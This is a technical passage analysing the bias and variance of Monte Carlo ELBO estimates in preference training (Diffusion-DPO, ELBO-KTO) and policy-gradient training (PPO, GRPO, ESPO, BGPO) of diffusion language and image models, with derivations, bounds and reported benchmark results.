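*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) uses the same kind of argument for a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The bound averages n likelihood weights inside a logarithm. Because the logarithm is concave, the bound rises with n, and it approaches the true log-likelihood if the weights are bounded. Averaging preference scores, however, leads to the limit ℓ(s), which still contains the ELBO gap.

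For the score that is 3 or −1, the expected losses are:

| Samples averaged inside the log-sigmoid | Expected loss | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.681 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.497 | 0.184 |
| 8 | 0.361 | 0.048 |
| no noise | 0.313 | 0 |

With two samples, the mean is 3 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time, and 1 the other half, which halves the bias. When the scatter grows with the score, a second sample moves the minimum of the loss from a mean score of 0.45 to 0.95.

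The sampled scores must be averaged before the log-sigmoid is applied. Averaging n separate losses reduces the variance, but the expected value is still the one-sample upper bound. The gradients of the two methods differ only in how they weight the samples. Separate losses multiply each sample's gradient by its own weight σ(−ŝ), here 0.047 for the score of 3 and 0.731 for the score of −1. A loss on the averaged score gives both gradients the weight 0.269.

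Other loss functions change the size of the bias. Lee and colleagues train on the squared difference between a target and the score, for which the bias is exactly V. Two independent samples could remove it, because the product of their differences from the target has a mean equal to the squared difference for the exact score. The textbook's final "practical surrogate" for Diffusion-DPO drops the log-sigmoid and leaves a weighted sum of error differences. This loss is linear, so it has no Jensen bias, and one sample gives an unbiased estimate for both targets. But it loses the weight that reduces the influence of well-ranked pairs, and the policy can lower the loss without limit by making ever worse predictions for the rejected image.

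### What image and video training has measured

Diffusion-DPO worked with one noise sample per pair. Wallace and colleagues used it to fine-tune the image generator SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, a set of human choices between generated images. Lee and colleagues later compared the result with the original SDXL using automatic scoring. The overall preference score rose from 11.30 to 11.59, the score for agreement with the prompt from 0.826 to 0.834, and the aesthetics score from 5.953 to 6.049. The gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't show what more samples would have added.

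Yang and colleagues investigated why training was unstable. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic with the noise level t drawn from 0 to 1,000, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected images both fell, with large fluctuations. They then computed an importance weight for each noise level, the ratio of a denoising step's probability under the policy to its probability under the reversed noising process. All weights below 0.9 occurred at t ≤ 63, where the image is nearly clean. Restricting t to between 60 and 1,000 made training steadier and widened the gap between the two rewards, though both still fell. Pruning low-weight levels during training and reweighting the rest made the reward of preferred images rise and that of rejected images fall.

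They attribute the instability to high gradient variance, but reward curves alone aren't enough to show this. High variance at low noise levels is plausible, since LLaDA 1.5 also had its largest gradient variance at the lowest noise level measured. However, their remedy of leaving out noise levels changes the average that defines s, so the new loss is a biased estimate of both the intended loss and the original upper bound.

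The closest comparison of one noise sample with several comes from video. In *Diffusion-APO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sum the gradients from five noise levels before each update. They started from a fine-tuned version of the Wan2.1 image-to-video model and used 19,000 human-annotated samples, each pairing a clean video with a distorted one. To equalise computation, they trained Diffusion-DPO for 500 steps and their own method for 100. Annotators then checked videos for 400 test prompts.

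| | Share of distorted videos |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.0% ± 2.0 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 500 steps | 15.0% ± 1.5 |
| Diffusion-APO, 100 steps | 8.0% ± 1.0 |
| Diffusion-APO without random shifts of the noise levels | 9.0% ± 1.0 |

This is a large difference for the same compute, but it isn't evidence about the bias, because the method adds gradients after the log-sigmoid has weighted each one. The method reduces variance but doesn't change the one-sample upper bound.

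Diffusion-APO also changes which noise levels are used in training. It takes four of its five noise levels from the noisiest fifth of the range, where uniform sampling would put one on average, and places them near the steps that the model visits when generating. Changing the emphasis on different noise levels can have a large effect even without extra samples. When Lee and colleagues replaced constant weights on the noise levels with weights that favour noisier images, their model's win rate over SDXL on aesthetics rose from 70.8% to 79.2%. The choice of noise levels could therefore explain part or all of Diffusion-APO's advantage.

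*Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) studies a neighbouring field, score distillation, in which a frozen diffusion model guides the training of something else. Its experiments cross uniform and importance-weighted noise levels with independent and stratified draws, in 18 batch configurations totalling 4,320 runs. Stratified draws spread the samples evenly over the range. This design can separate the effect of how many samples are used from the effect of how they are chosen, which the video comparison cannot do.

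### One sample or several

If the goal is to minimize the upper bound, there is a strong case for using one noise sample per pair. There is no bias to remove, so only variance matters, and it is usually better to add pairs than to draw more samples per pair, as in the calculation for LLaDA 1.5. Large public preference datasets make extra pairs easy to find.

The case for several samples is stronger when each pair is hard to produce. Zhu, Chen and colleagues also train on videos that the policy generates during training, and they note that using each video at several noise levels reduces the share of total compute that goes to generation. If the goal is to minimize the intended loss, the bias is a reason to use several samples regardless of the number of pairs.

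Someone who already evaluates five noise levels per pair could average the five scores and use the result to give all five gradients a common weight. This would need no new noise samples, but the policy would have to be run on every noisy copy before any gradient could be weighted, which takes more memory or a second forward pass. Training on the same pairs and noise levels, once with separate weights and once with a common weight, would show how much the bias matters for the finished images.

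## ELBO-KTO: bounds for single answers rated good or bad

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. But much of the feedback that products collect is a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on these single labels. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them. The sigmoid has this shape, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

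### The loss for one answer

Write r = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) for the margin of an answer, which is how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does. KTO compares r with a baseline z_0:

- for a desirable answer, loss = λ_D · { 1 − σ( β(r − z_0) ) },
- for an undesirable answer, loss = λ_U · { 1 − σ( β(z_0 − r) ) }.

The two weights compensate for unequal numbers of each label. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D to between 10 and 15 when there is one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones.

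The baseline is the average margin of the answers that the policy would generate, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference. Generating those answers during training is slow, so KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the resulting margins, and replaces a negative average with 0. This estimate is biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

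Vaibhav Jindal and colleagues adapted KTO to masked diffusion models in October 2025, in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*. Their method, ELBO-KTO, estimates the margin from ELBOs, r̂ = B̂_θ(y) − B̂_ref(y), and shares noise levels and maskings between the two models. Its baseline is the mean estimated margin of the m answers in the batch, b̂ = (1/m) · Σ r̂_i. With q_i = +1 for a desirable answer and −1 for an undesirable one, the score and the batch loss are

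ŝ_i = β · q_i · (r̂_i − b̂), loss = (1/m) · Σ λ_i · { 1 − σ(ŝ_i) }.

Suppose a batch has two desirable answers with margins of 6 and −1 and two undesirable ones with margins of 2 and −3. The baseline b̂ is 1. With β = 0.1, the scores are 0.5 and −0.2 for the desirable answers and −0.1 and 0.4 for the undesirable ones. With both weights at 1, the batch loss is 0.46. The gradient treats b̂ as a constant, so it still pushes every desirable answer up and every undesirable one down.

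The batch mean b̂ requires no extra computation, but it is a different baseline rather than an estimate of the KL divergence, since it can be negative and a KL divergence can't. Ethayarajh and colleagues used mismatched answers because the matched ones are often chosen as clearly good or clearly bad examples and have unusually large margins. The batch mean is computed from those matched answers, so it rises when a batch happens to contain mostly good ones.

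The bounds for ELBO-KTO limit the difference between the noisy loss and the same loss computed from exact ELBOs, including those in the batch mean. They don't cover the change of baseline or the ELBO gap. In DPO, part of that gap can cancel between two answers to the same prompt, but in ELBO-KTO it can cancel only against the average gap of unrelated answers in the batch.

### The variance of a centred margin

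All four bounds depend on Ψ, the Monte Carlo variance of r̂_i − b̂ averaged over the batch. Let v be the variance of one estimated margin and c the covariance of two. The mean b̂ contains r̂_i once and the other m − 1 margins once each, all divided by m, so

Cov( r̂_i, b̂ ) = Var b̂ = { v + (m − 1)c } / m.

The variance of the difference is then

Var( r̂_i − b̂ ) = v − 2 Cov( r̂_i, b̂ ) + Var b̂ = v − { v + (m − 1)c } / m = ((m − 1)/m) · (v − c) = Ψ.

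The label q_i only changes a sign, so it does not affect the variance. Jindal and colleagues assume that the estimated margins are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Taken literally, this would make all the exact margins equal, which would defeat the purpose of labeling answers good or bad. The formula still holds without the assumption if v and c are batch averages.

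The variance of ŝ_i is on average β²Ψ, and this is the quantity to compare with V for DPO.

Jindal and colleagues prove that no other baseline shared by every answer in the batch gives a smaller Ψ. Let b be any such baseline, and write b = b̂ + d. Each centred margin becomes (r̂_i − b̂) − d. The terms r̂_i − b̂ sum to zero over the batch, so their covariances with d also sum to zero. The average variance is therefore Ψ + Var d, which is smallest when d is constant.

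This result is limited because Ψ cannot determine where the baseline should lie. A baseline of b̂ + 100 has the same Ψ as b̂, although it would push almost every score onto a flat part of the sigmoid. The batch mean also reduces the variance only slightly. With independent draws for each answer, c is 0, and the variance is v without a baseline and (m − 1)v/m with the batch mean. That is a reduction of one-eighth at the batch size of 8 that Jindal and colleagues used.

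### The sigmoid's constants and the four bounds

The slope of σ(z) is p(1 − p), where p = σ(z), and its maximum is 1/4, at p = 1/2. The link is σ(βu) as a function of the centred margin u, so by the chain rule its Lipschitz constant is β/4.

Differentiating again gives β² · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). To find its extremes, set the derivative with respect to p to zero:

1 − 6p + 6p² = 0, so p = ½ · (1 ± 1/√3).

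At both solutions, p(1 − p) is 1/6 and |1 − 2p| is 1/√3, so the smoothness constant is β²/(6√3), or about 0.096β². The curve bends most at scores of about ±1.3 and does not bend at 0.

Now let λ be the larger of the two weights, and let N be the variance of the gradient ∇r̂_i, summed over parameters and averaged over the batch. Let G be an upper limit on the length of the exact gradient ∇r_i, and H the root mean square length of the estimated one. If the draws are independent from answer to answer, the bounds for a batch are:

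| Quantity | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Size of the loss bias | λ · (β/4) · √Ψ |
| Variance of the loss | λ² · (β²/16) · Ψ |
| Length of the gradient bias | λ · β²/(6√3) · G · √Ψ + λ · (β/4) · √N |
| Variance of the gradient | { λ · (β/4) · √(N/m) + λ · β²/(6√3) · H · √Ψ }² |

The proofs follow the same pattern as those for LLaDA 1.5. In the two gradient bounds, β/4 limits the weight on each answer's gradient, and β²/(6√3) limits how much an error in the centred margin can change that weight.

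Three of the bounds can be tightened. The variance bound for the loss doesn't shrink as the batch grows, because its proof allows the errors of all the answers to be correlated. If the draws are independent, changing one margin in a batch of m answers changes the batch loss by at most (2(m − 1)/m²)(λβ/4) times the change in the margin. The Efron-Stein inequality, which adds up the effects of redrawing one input at a time, then gives a variance of at most 4/m times the published bound, or half of it for a batch of 8.

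The second term of the gradient bias, which contains √N, remains even when Ψ is 0. As in DPO, only the covariance of the weight and the gradient can contribute, so this term can be replaced with λ · β²/(6√3) · √(ΨN).

The bounds on the bias also use the larger weight for every answer. If desirable answers have weight 10, undesirable answers have weight 1, and one answer in eleven is desirable, the average weight is only 1.8. This average can replace λ if all centred margins are equally noisy.

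In proving the gradient variance bound, Jindal and colleagues mistakenly replace the mean of a product of two squares with the product of the squares' means. They cite the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which does not justify this. If two quantities are both 10 in 1% of draws and 0 otherwise, the mean of the product of their squares is 100, while the product of the squares' means is 1. In the proof, the two quantities are the error of the weight and the length of the gradient, which come from the same noised copies and may well be large together. Replacing H with an upper limit on the length of the gradient in every draw, like the C in LLaDA 1.5, repairs the step.

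### A bias that can have either sign

| | Log-sigmoid (DPO) | Sigmoid (KTO) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at score z | −log σ(z) | 1 − σ(z) |
| Range of the loss | 0 to infinity | 0 to 1 |
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1/4 |
| Smoothness constant | 1/4 | 1/(6√3) |
| Bias of the loss | never negative | either sign |
| Second-order limit for score variance V | V/8 | V/(12√3) |

The sigmoid is convex at negative scores and concave at positive ones. Noise therefore raises the average loss for answers the policy treats correctly and lowers it for answers it gets wrong, at least when the noisy scores stay on one side of zero. If a score of 2 has an error of +2 or −2, equally likely, the two possible losses are 0.018 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.259, while the correct loss is 0.119. At a score of −2, the same noise makes the average loss too low by the same 0.140. A batch containing both kinds of answer could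 therefore have almost no bias in its average loss, even though the loss for each answer is wrong.

The last row of the table gives a bound for KTO that Jindal and colleagues do not derive. It follows from the same tangent argument as V/8 for DPO, which limits the size of the bias to half the smoothness constant times the variance. Averaged over a batch, this gives

size of the loss bias ≤ λ · β²/(12√3) · Ψ.

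The second-order bound is smaller than the published one whenever β²Ψ is below 27. When β²Ψ is above 16, the published bound exceeds λ and is uninformative, because no loss can be larger than λ. The second-order bound is therefore tighter wherever the published one is informative. In the example with a score of 2, the actual bias is 0.14, the second-order bound is 0.19, and the published bound is 0.5.

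The missing convexity also matters for image models, to which *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) had earlier applied KTO. Its loss, which *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) writes out for a robot-control task, takes the average over noise levels outside the sigmoid. Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to the sigmoid as a whole, so this loss, unlike that of Diffusion-DPO, isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the intended one.

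A model can be trained on single labels with a convex loss. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes Binary Classifier Optimization, which applies the cross-entropy loss to each answer and gives an upper bound on the DPO loss. With ELBO estimates, this loss would again be biased upward for every answer if the baseline is unbiased. For models with exact likelihoods, though, KTO's bounded sigmoid seems to help. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the log-sigmoid, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.5% to 42.5%.

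One proposed reason for KTO's advantage is that the sigmoid is flat at both ends. An answer with an extreme score has almost no influence on the gradient, so training tends to ignore mislabelled examples. When scores are estimated, random error in the estimate can also push an answer onto a flat end, leaving it with almost no influence on that step.

### Sharing noise across the batch

The formula for Ψ suggests that it is also lower when the errors of different answers rise and fall together, because c is then positive and subtracting the batch mean removes the common part. Jindal and colleagues therefore propose using the same random numbers for all answers in a batch, but they leave testing this to future work, citing lack of time.

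A positive c is plausible but not certain. Answers can share a noise level, but they have different lengths and words, so a shared masking pattern hides unrelated tokens. Training also pushes the margins of good and bad answers apart. If this push is stronger at some noise levels than at others, drawing one of those levels raises the estimated margins of the good answers and lowers those of the bad ones. The average covariance in a balanced batch could then be slightly negative. The possible harm to Ψ is small, because Ψ = v − Var b̂ can never exceed v. With a batch of 8, that maximum is only v/8 above the value independent draws give.

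Shared draws are more of a concern for the gradient. With independent draws, averaging over the batch divides the gradient noise N by m. Shared draws can make the noise of several desirable answers point the same way, so it no longer averages out. Between a desirable and an undesirable answer, positively correlated noise partly cancels because their weights have opposite signs. The general gradient bound includes a covariance term for these correlations, but its proof ignores the signs of the weights. For one desirable and one undesirable answer with exactly opposite gradient noise, the bound's gradient noise term is zero, although the two errors add up.

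### Results against the base model

Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct, the starting model of LLaDA 1.5, on two public data sets, with one pass over each and both weights set to 1. The first, kto-mix-14k, has about 13,500 labelled training examples. For this set, they used β = 0.1 and eight noised copies per answer. The second, UltraFeedback-Binary, has 61,100 training pairs, which they split into single answers. Here they used β = 0.2 and four copies. They computed the reference model's estimates in advance and stored the masks to reuse them for the policy. For kto-mix-14k, the whole process took about three and a half hours on eight H100 GPUs.

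GPT-4o mini compared the trained model's answers with the base model's on held-out prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and a model won only if it was preferred both times. All other outcomes counted as ties, and the adjusted win rate counts a tie as half a win.

| Answers compared with the base model's | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
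| Answers labelled desirable | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| Answers labelled undesirable | 47.3% | 40.0% |

The 90% intervals for ELBO-KTO are 63.7% to 68.0% and 60.9% to 63.7%, and a second judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave 63.8% and 62.2%. The gain over the base model is solid by this measure, though no people took part in the evaluation. Jindal and colleagues warn that LLaDA 1.5 was trained on different data, which makes the comparison with it unequal, but they still conclude that unpaired training can be more sample-efficient. Supporting that conclusion would require a DPO run on the same data, which they do not report. Both data sets also started as preference pairs, so neither tests feedback that was unpaired from the beginning.

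The GSM8K score rose from 79.5 to 82.8 after training on UltraFeedback-Binary. Scores also rose from 63.9 to 64.4 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and from 29.0 to 29.7 on GPQA. The HumanEval score stayed at 42.7, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 78.0 to 77.3.

### Which ablations isolate variance?

The paper's only ablation of the estimator removes the baseline. Across three combinations of β and learning rate, using the batch mean as the baseline raised the win rate on kto-mix-14k by 5.3 to 9.3 points. Jindal and colleagues credit this to centring, which keeps scores on the steep part of the sigmoid and, they argue, reduces gradient variance. The first explanation is convincing, but the second is doubtful because each answer's gradient has its largest weight on the steep part, which magnifies noise as well as signal. The batch mean also lowers Ψ by only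 one-eighth, which is unlikely to explain such a large gain. A baseline helps even when the likelihoods have no sampling noise. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed it from KTO for ordinary language models, the GSM8K score fell by 4.0 points.

Jindal and colleagues presented better evidence in slides at a workshop in April 2026. The November 2025 version of the paper lacks these results. The workshop had no formal proceedings, according to ReALM-GEN's *Real-World Constrained and Preference-Aligned Flow and Diffusion-Based Models* (2026). As before, "4×2" means four noise levels with two maskings each.

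| Change | Adjusted win rates |
|---|---|
| More copies: 2×1, 4×1, 8×1 | 57.0%, 62.5%, 65.9% |
| Eight copies, different splits: 1×8, 4×2, 8×1 | 66.0%, 64.6%, 65.9% |
| Separate or shared draws for policy and reference | 61.1%, 65.9% |

The comparison of separate and shared draws best isolates the effect of variance reduction, because the exact scores and the number of copies stay the same. The gain of 4.8 points is larger than the uncertainty from the test prompts, but each setting seems to have been trained only once. Using more copies also helped, but required more computation.

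Measurements from LLaDA 1.5 indicate how noisy these scores might be. Its score variance of 1.0 with eight shared copies is for two answers at β = 0.2, so one answer at β = 0.1 would have an eighth of that variance. After centring, β²Ψ is about 0.11, and the second-order bound limits the bias of the loss to 0.005. With separate draws, the same conversion gives a β²Ψ of about 120, and both bounds on the bias are above 1, too large to be useful. If the noise is normally distributed, an answer whose correct score is 0 would then get on average only a seventh of its proper weight in the gradient. The run with separate draws still reached 61.1%, which may be because its optimiser, AdamW, rescales small gradients.

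The win rates for different splits of eight copies do not fit the theory. By the LLaDA 1.5 figures, eight maskings at one noise level should give about six times the score variance and three times the gradient variance of one masking at each of eight levels, but the win rates are the same. One level with eight maskings should also give noisier scores than two levels with one masking each, yet its win rate was nine points higher. The slides nonetheless describe the ablations as "confirming theory", mentioning only the number of copies and the shared draws. They report no measurements of Ψ or of the gradient variance, so it is unclear whether the variances in these runs followed the formula.

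## Policy-gradient training: when the estimated score is exponentiated

DPO and KTO learn from answers that people or models have already judged. In policy-gradient training, the model generates new answers as it learns, a reward function scores them, and each update makes the better ones more likely. The usual algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compare each answer's likelihood under two versions of the model. A masked diffusion model has to estimate these likelihoods, and the training objective now exponentiates the estimates, which can magnify an error without limit.

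### Where the ELBO estimates enter

Generating answers is slow, so developers often make several updates with the same batch. After the first update, the policy in training differs from the old policy π_old that wrote the answers. A likelihood ratio corrects for this:

objective = E{ ρ · A }, where ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x).

The average is over answers sampled from the old policy. The advantage A is an answer's reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO generates a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward. If an answer had probability 0.010 under the old policy and has 0.012 now, its ratio is 1.2 and its advantage is multiplied by 1.2.

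Both algorithms also penalise the KL divergence from the reference model, the same average log-ratio that serves as KTO's baseline.

For a masked diffusion model, ELBO estimates replace the log-likelihoods:

d̂ = B̂_θ(y) − B̂_old(y), ρ̂ = exp(d̂).

The log-ratio d̂ takes the place of the score estimator, and V now stands for its variance.

### Is the analysis simpler without the log-sigmoid?

LLaDA 1.5 (Zhu et al.) proposes using its variance reduction in PPO and GRPO too, and says the analysis "becomes even simpler" there because the log-sigmoid is gone. This is right for a KL penalty that PPO subtracts from the reward. The penalty is β times a difference of two ELBOs, so its estimate is unbiased and has β² times the variance of the estimated difference.

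It is wrong for the ratio. The slope of e^d is e^d itself, so the exponential has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all scores. By Jensen's inequality, the estimated ratio is too high on average. For normally distributed errors,

E ρ̂ = ρ · e^(V/2) and Var ρ̂ / (E ρ̂)² = e^V − 1.

The mean ratio is 1.65 times too large when the estimated log-ratio has variance V = 1, and 3.0 times too large when V = 2.2. LLaDA 1.5 had a score variance of 2.2 with four shared copies, but that score covers two answers and includes the factor β = 0.2. The log-ratio of a single answer has no such factor, so its variance would be 2.2 / (2 × 0.2²) = 27.5, and the mean ratio would be about 940,000 times too large. The old policy is usually much closer to the current policy than the reference model is, which makes shared sampling more effective. Still, each four-copy ELBO estimate had a variance of about 13,600,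 so keeping V below 1 requires a correlation above 0.99996 between the two policies' estimates.

For errors with other distributions, V alone puts no upper limit on the bias. Suppose the true log-ratio is 0, so the true ratio is 1, and the estimated log-ratio is 20 in one draw out of 400 and −0.05 in the rest. V is about 1, but the mean estimated ratio is about 1.2 million. With the log-sigmoid, the same V would guarantee a bias of at most 0.125.

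A bound therefore needs a further assumption. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, assume that d̂ always lies between −K and K. On that interval, the exponential has a Lipschitz constant of e^K, and the GRPO objective changes by at most |A| for each unit of change in the ratio. They obtain

size of the bias ≤ |A| · e^K · ( √V + V/2 ), Monte Carlo variance ≤ A² · e^(2K) · V.

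The V/2 term appears because the derivation goes through the mean ratio. Applying the two Lipschitz constants directly gives |A| · e^K · √V, without that term. The larger problem is e^K, which is 2.7 for K = 1 but 22,000 for K = 10. Liu and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that the two policies are only a few updates apart and that clipping and the KL penalty keep them close. But this closeness guarantees only that the true difference d is small. The estimate d̂ can still be large if the two models use separate maskings.

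The exponential does no harm in the first update after generation. The policy and the old policy are then the same, so with shared sampling d̂ is 0 and the ratio is 1 in every draw. The gradient is A · ∇B̂_θ(y), an unbiased estimate of the gradient based on the exact ELBO. In later updates on the same answers, the average objective for normal errors is A · ρ · e^(V/2), so training can raise it on good answers by making the likelihood estimate noisier, whereas the noisy DPO loss rewards less noise.

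### What clipping does to a noisy ratio

PPO and GRPO limit the ratio by maximising

min{ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A },

where clip moves any value outside the range to its nearer end. For a good answer (positive A), the objective stops growing at ρ = 1 + ε, and the gradient beyond that point is zero. For a bad answer, the gradient is zero below 1 − ε, but nothing limits a ratio that is too high.

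The table gives the average weight on an answer's gradient when the true ratio is 1 and ε is 0.2, the value Liu and colleagues used. An exact ratio would give both kinds of answer a weight of 1. The calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed and independent of the noise in the gradient.

| V | Mean ratio, unclipped | Relative variance, unclipped | Weight on good answers | Weight on bad answers |
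|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 1.47 |
| 2.2 | 3.00 | 8.03 | 0.26 | 2.85 |

Clipping caps the inflated ratios of good answers, but it also makes training suppress bad answers more strongly than it reinforces good ones, about four times as strongly at V = 1. Even at V = 0.1, noise alone removes more than a third of the weight on good answers.

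### Dividing the log-ratio by the answer's length

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* introduces ELBO-based Sequence-level Policy Optimization (ESPO), which treats the whole answer as one action. The paper reports that the plain ratio is "practically unusable" because the log-ratio grows with the number of tokens L. ESPO instead uses exp(d̂/L), where d̂ is the estimated log-ratio.

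ESPO divides the estimated log-ratio by the answer length L, which reduces the variance inside the exponential from V to V/L². With L = 256, a V of 27.5 becomes 0.0004, and the inflation practically disappears. But the true ratio also shrinks, from 12.9 for the whole answer to 1.01, so most of the correction for using old answers is lost. Clipping the normalised ratio at 1.2 would still allow the whole answer's likelihood to grow by a factor of 1.2^256, or about 10^20. Because the normalised ratio no longer gives the expected reward of the new policy, ESPO is best understood as optimising a different objective that tolerates noise.

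Ou and colleagues compared four versions on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, combining whole-answer or token-by-token ratios with either ELBO estimates or a one-step approximation. The approximation computes each token's probability separately, without the rest of the answer as context, and neither version that used it learned much. The token-by-token ELBO version improved at first and then collapsed. Only the whole-answer ELBO version, which ESPO uses, learned steadily. Ou and colleagues attribute the collapse to one token's share of the ELBO having no probabilistic meaning, but noise may also contribute. In the basic form of the ELBO, a masked token's log-probability is multiplied by 1/t, and a token-level ratio exponentiates the result. At t = 0.01, a change of 0.05 in the log-probability gives a ratio of e^5, or about 148.

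ESPO raised the average Sudoku accuracy of LLaDA 8B Instruct from 15.7% to 86.0%. It also raised accuracy on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, from 18.7% to 81.0%. The gains were smaller on GSM8K (75.9% to 82.0%) and MATH (37.0% to 39.5%).

### The KL penalty as a separate loss

GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and then the estimator has to have the right gradient as well as the right average. Write D for log( π_θ / π_ref ) on one answer. Ou and colleagues compared three estimators:

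- k1 = D,
- k2 = D²/2,
- k3 = e^(−D) − 1 + D.

The linear estimator, k1, is the simplest to analyse, but it doesn't restrain the policy. For exact likelihoods, the gradient of log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own answers, so differentiating k1 gives no signal on average. In the reported Sudoku run, the k1 estimate fell far below zero, which a KL divergence cannot do, and the reward collapsed. One possible explanation is that training can lower k1 by widening the ELBO gap without changing the likelihood.

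The gradient of k2 is correct on average for exact likelihoods, and training with it was stable. With estimated ELBOs, k2 is too high by half the variance of D̂, which pushes the parameters towards less noisy estimates, as the DPO loss does. Using independent draws for the two factors in the gradient D̂ · ∇D̂ would remove this bias.

The standard KL estimator in GRPO, k3, contains an exponential again. If D is 0 and D̂ has normal errors with a variance of 27.5, k2 averages about 14 and k3 about 940,000. Ou and colleagues observed rare, extreme spikes in k3 and its gradient, and the run barely learned. They also gave k2 to diffu-GRPO, an earlier method based on the one-step approximation, but its Sudoku accuracy stayed below 27%, so switching to k2 isn't what makes ESPO work.

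### Fixed noise levels and complementary masks

Other remedies reduce V itself. In *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,000 texts and found that most of the variance of an ELBO estimate comes from the random noise level. They also found that the average loss was a smooth, increasing and convex function of that level. Their method, GDPO, therefore replaces the random levels with Gaussian quadrature, a rule for calculating the area under a curve from a few well-chosen points.

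The two-point rule evaluates the curve at t = 0.21 and t = 0.79 and takes the mean. If the average loss at level t is 50 + 100t², the area under the curve is 83.3. A single random level gives anything from 50 to 150, while the two-point rule gives the correct area because it is exact for all polynomials up to degree 3. For other curves, a small error remains that larger batches can't remove. Rojas and colleagues split the mean squared error into the square of this integration error and the variance from random masking, which falls as 1/(NK) for N levels with K maskings each. In repeated estimates on 1,000 texts, two or three levels with one masking each gave most of the benefit.

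In the earlier estimates for LLaDA 1.5, noise levels account for most of the score variance but less than a third of the gradient variance. Quadrature with four fixed levels would therefore reduce the score variance from 2.2 to roughly 0.5, but the gradient variance only from 2.5 to about 1.8, so it should improve the ratio more than the direction of the step.

GDPO outperformed diffu-GRPO on most of the mathematics, planning and code tests that Rojas and colleagues ran. Its published objective exponentiates the log-ratio without dividing it by length, an approach that Ou and colleagues could not get to work. Less noisy estimates may explain why it worked for GDPO, but neither group tested the other's combination of estimator and objective.

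To deal with the random masks, coupled sampling pairs each one with a second mask that hides exactly the tokens the first leaves visible. Gong and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in a variant of GRPO for DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for code. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of code models, describes this variant as building complementary mask noise. For example, if five of ten tokens each have a log-probability of −0.1 and the other five each have −0.9, the correct total is −5. At t = 0.5, a mask over the five likelier tokens gives an estimate of −1 and its partner gives −9, so their average is −5.

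This is standard antithetic sampling. Each pair takes two network passes, so it should be compared with two independent masks. Ou and colleagues adapted the method to masks that hide an exact number of tokens and state that it lowers the variance, but the benefit isn't guaranteed. Their version also has to include the case where no tokens are masked, which is paired with masking the whole answer. For example, if all ten tokens in an answer have a log-probability of −0.5, that pair gives −2.75 and every other pair gives −5.5, while the ordinary exact-number estimate is always −5. ESPO uses coupled and shared masks together, so its results don't show how much the coupling contributes.

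### More samples in the same memory

*Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the limit that memory places on the number of samples. The ratio exponentiates an average over n noised copies, so a direct implementation must keep the network's intermediate results for all n copies until it computes the gradient. On the hardware used in the paper, this limited an online version of VRPO to four copies, or two for code.

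Their method, BGPO, replaces the objective with a lower bound that is a plain sum over copies. Let d_j be the log-ratio from copy j. For good answers, BGPO uses e^d ≥ 1 + d, and for bad ones, Jensen's inequality:

- A ≥ 0: A · exp( mean of d_j ) ≥ A · mean of (1 + d_j),
- A < 0: A · exp( mean of d_j ) ≥ A · mean of exp(d_j).

The network can now process each copy separately, so memory use stays constant. In the first update after generation, every d_j is 0, and the bound has the same value and gradient as the original objective.

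In later updates, noise affects the two halves differently. The linear bound for good answers has no Jensen bias. For bad answers, the exponential is applied to each copy separately, so adding copies doesn't reduce the inflation, just as separate losses leave the bias of Diffusion-DPO unchanged. If the average of 16 copies has a variance of 0.1, a single copy has a variance of 1.6, and the mean ratio is 2.2 times too large instead of the 1.05 times that would result from exponentiating the average.

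One can also solve the memory problem exactly by first computing the ratio from all the copies without storing anything for the gradient, then processing the copies one by one with that ratio as a fixed weight. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such a scheme for continuous diffusion models, with a ratio computed over all noise levels and reused for each level's gradient. This requires an additional forward pass per copy, except in the first update, where the ratio is 1.

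| Copies per answer | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.6 | 79.3 |
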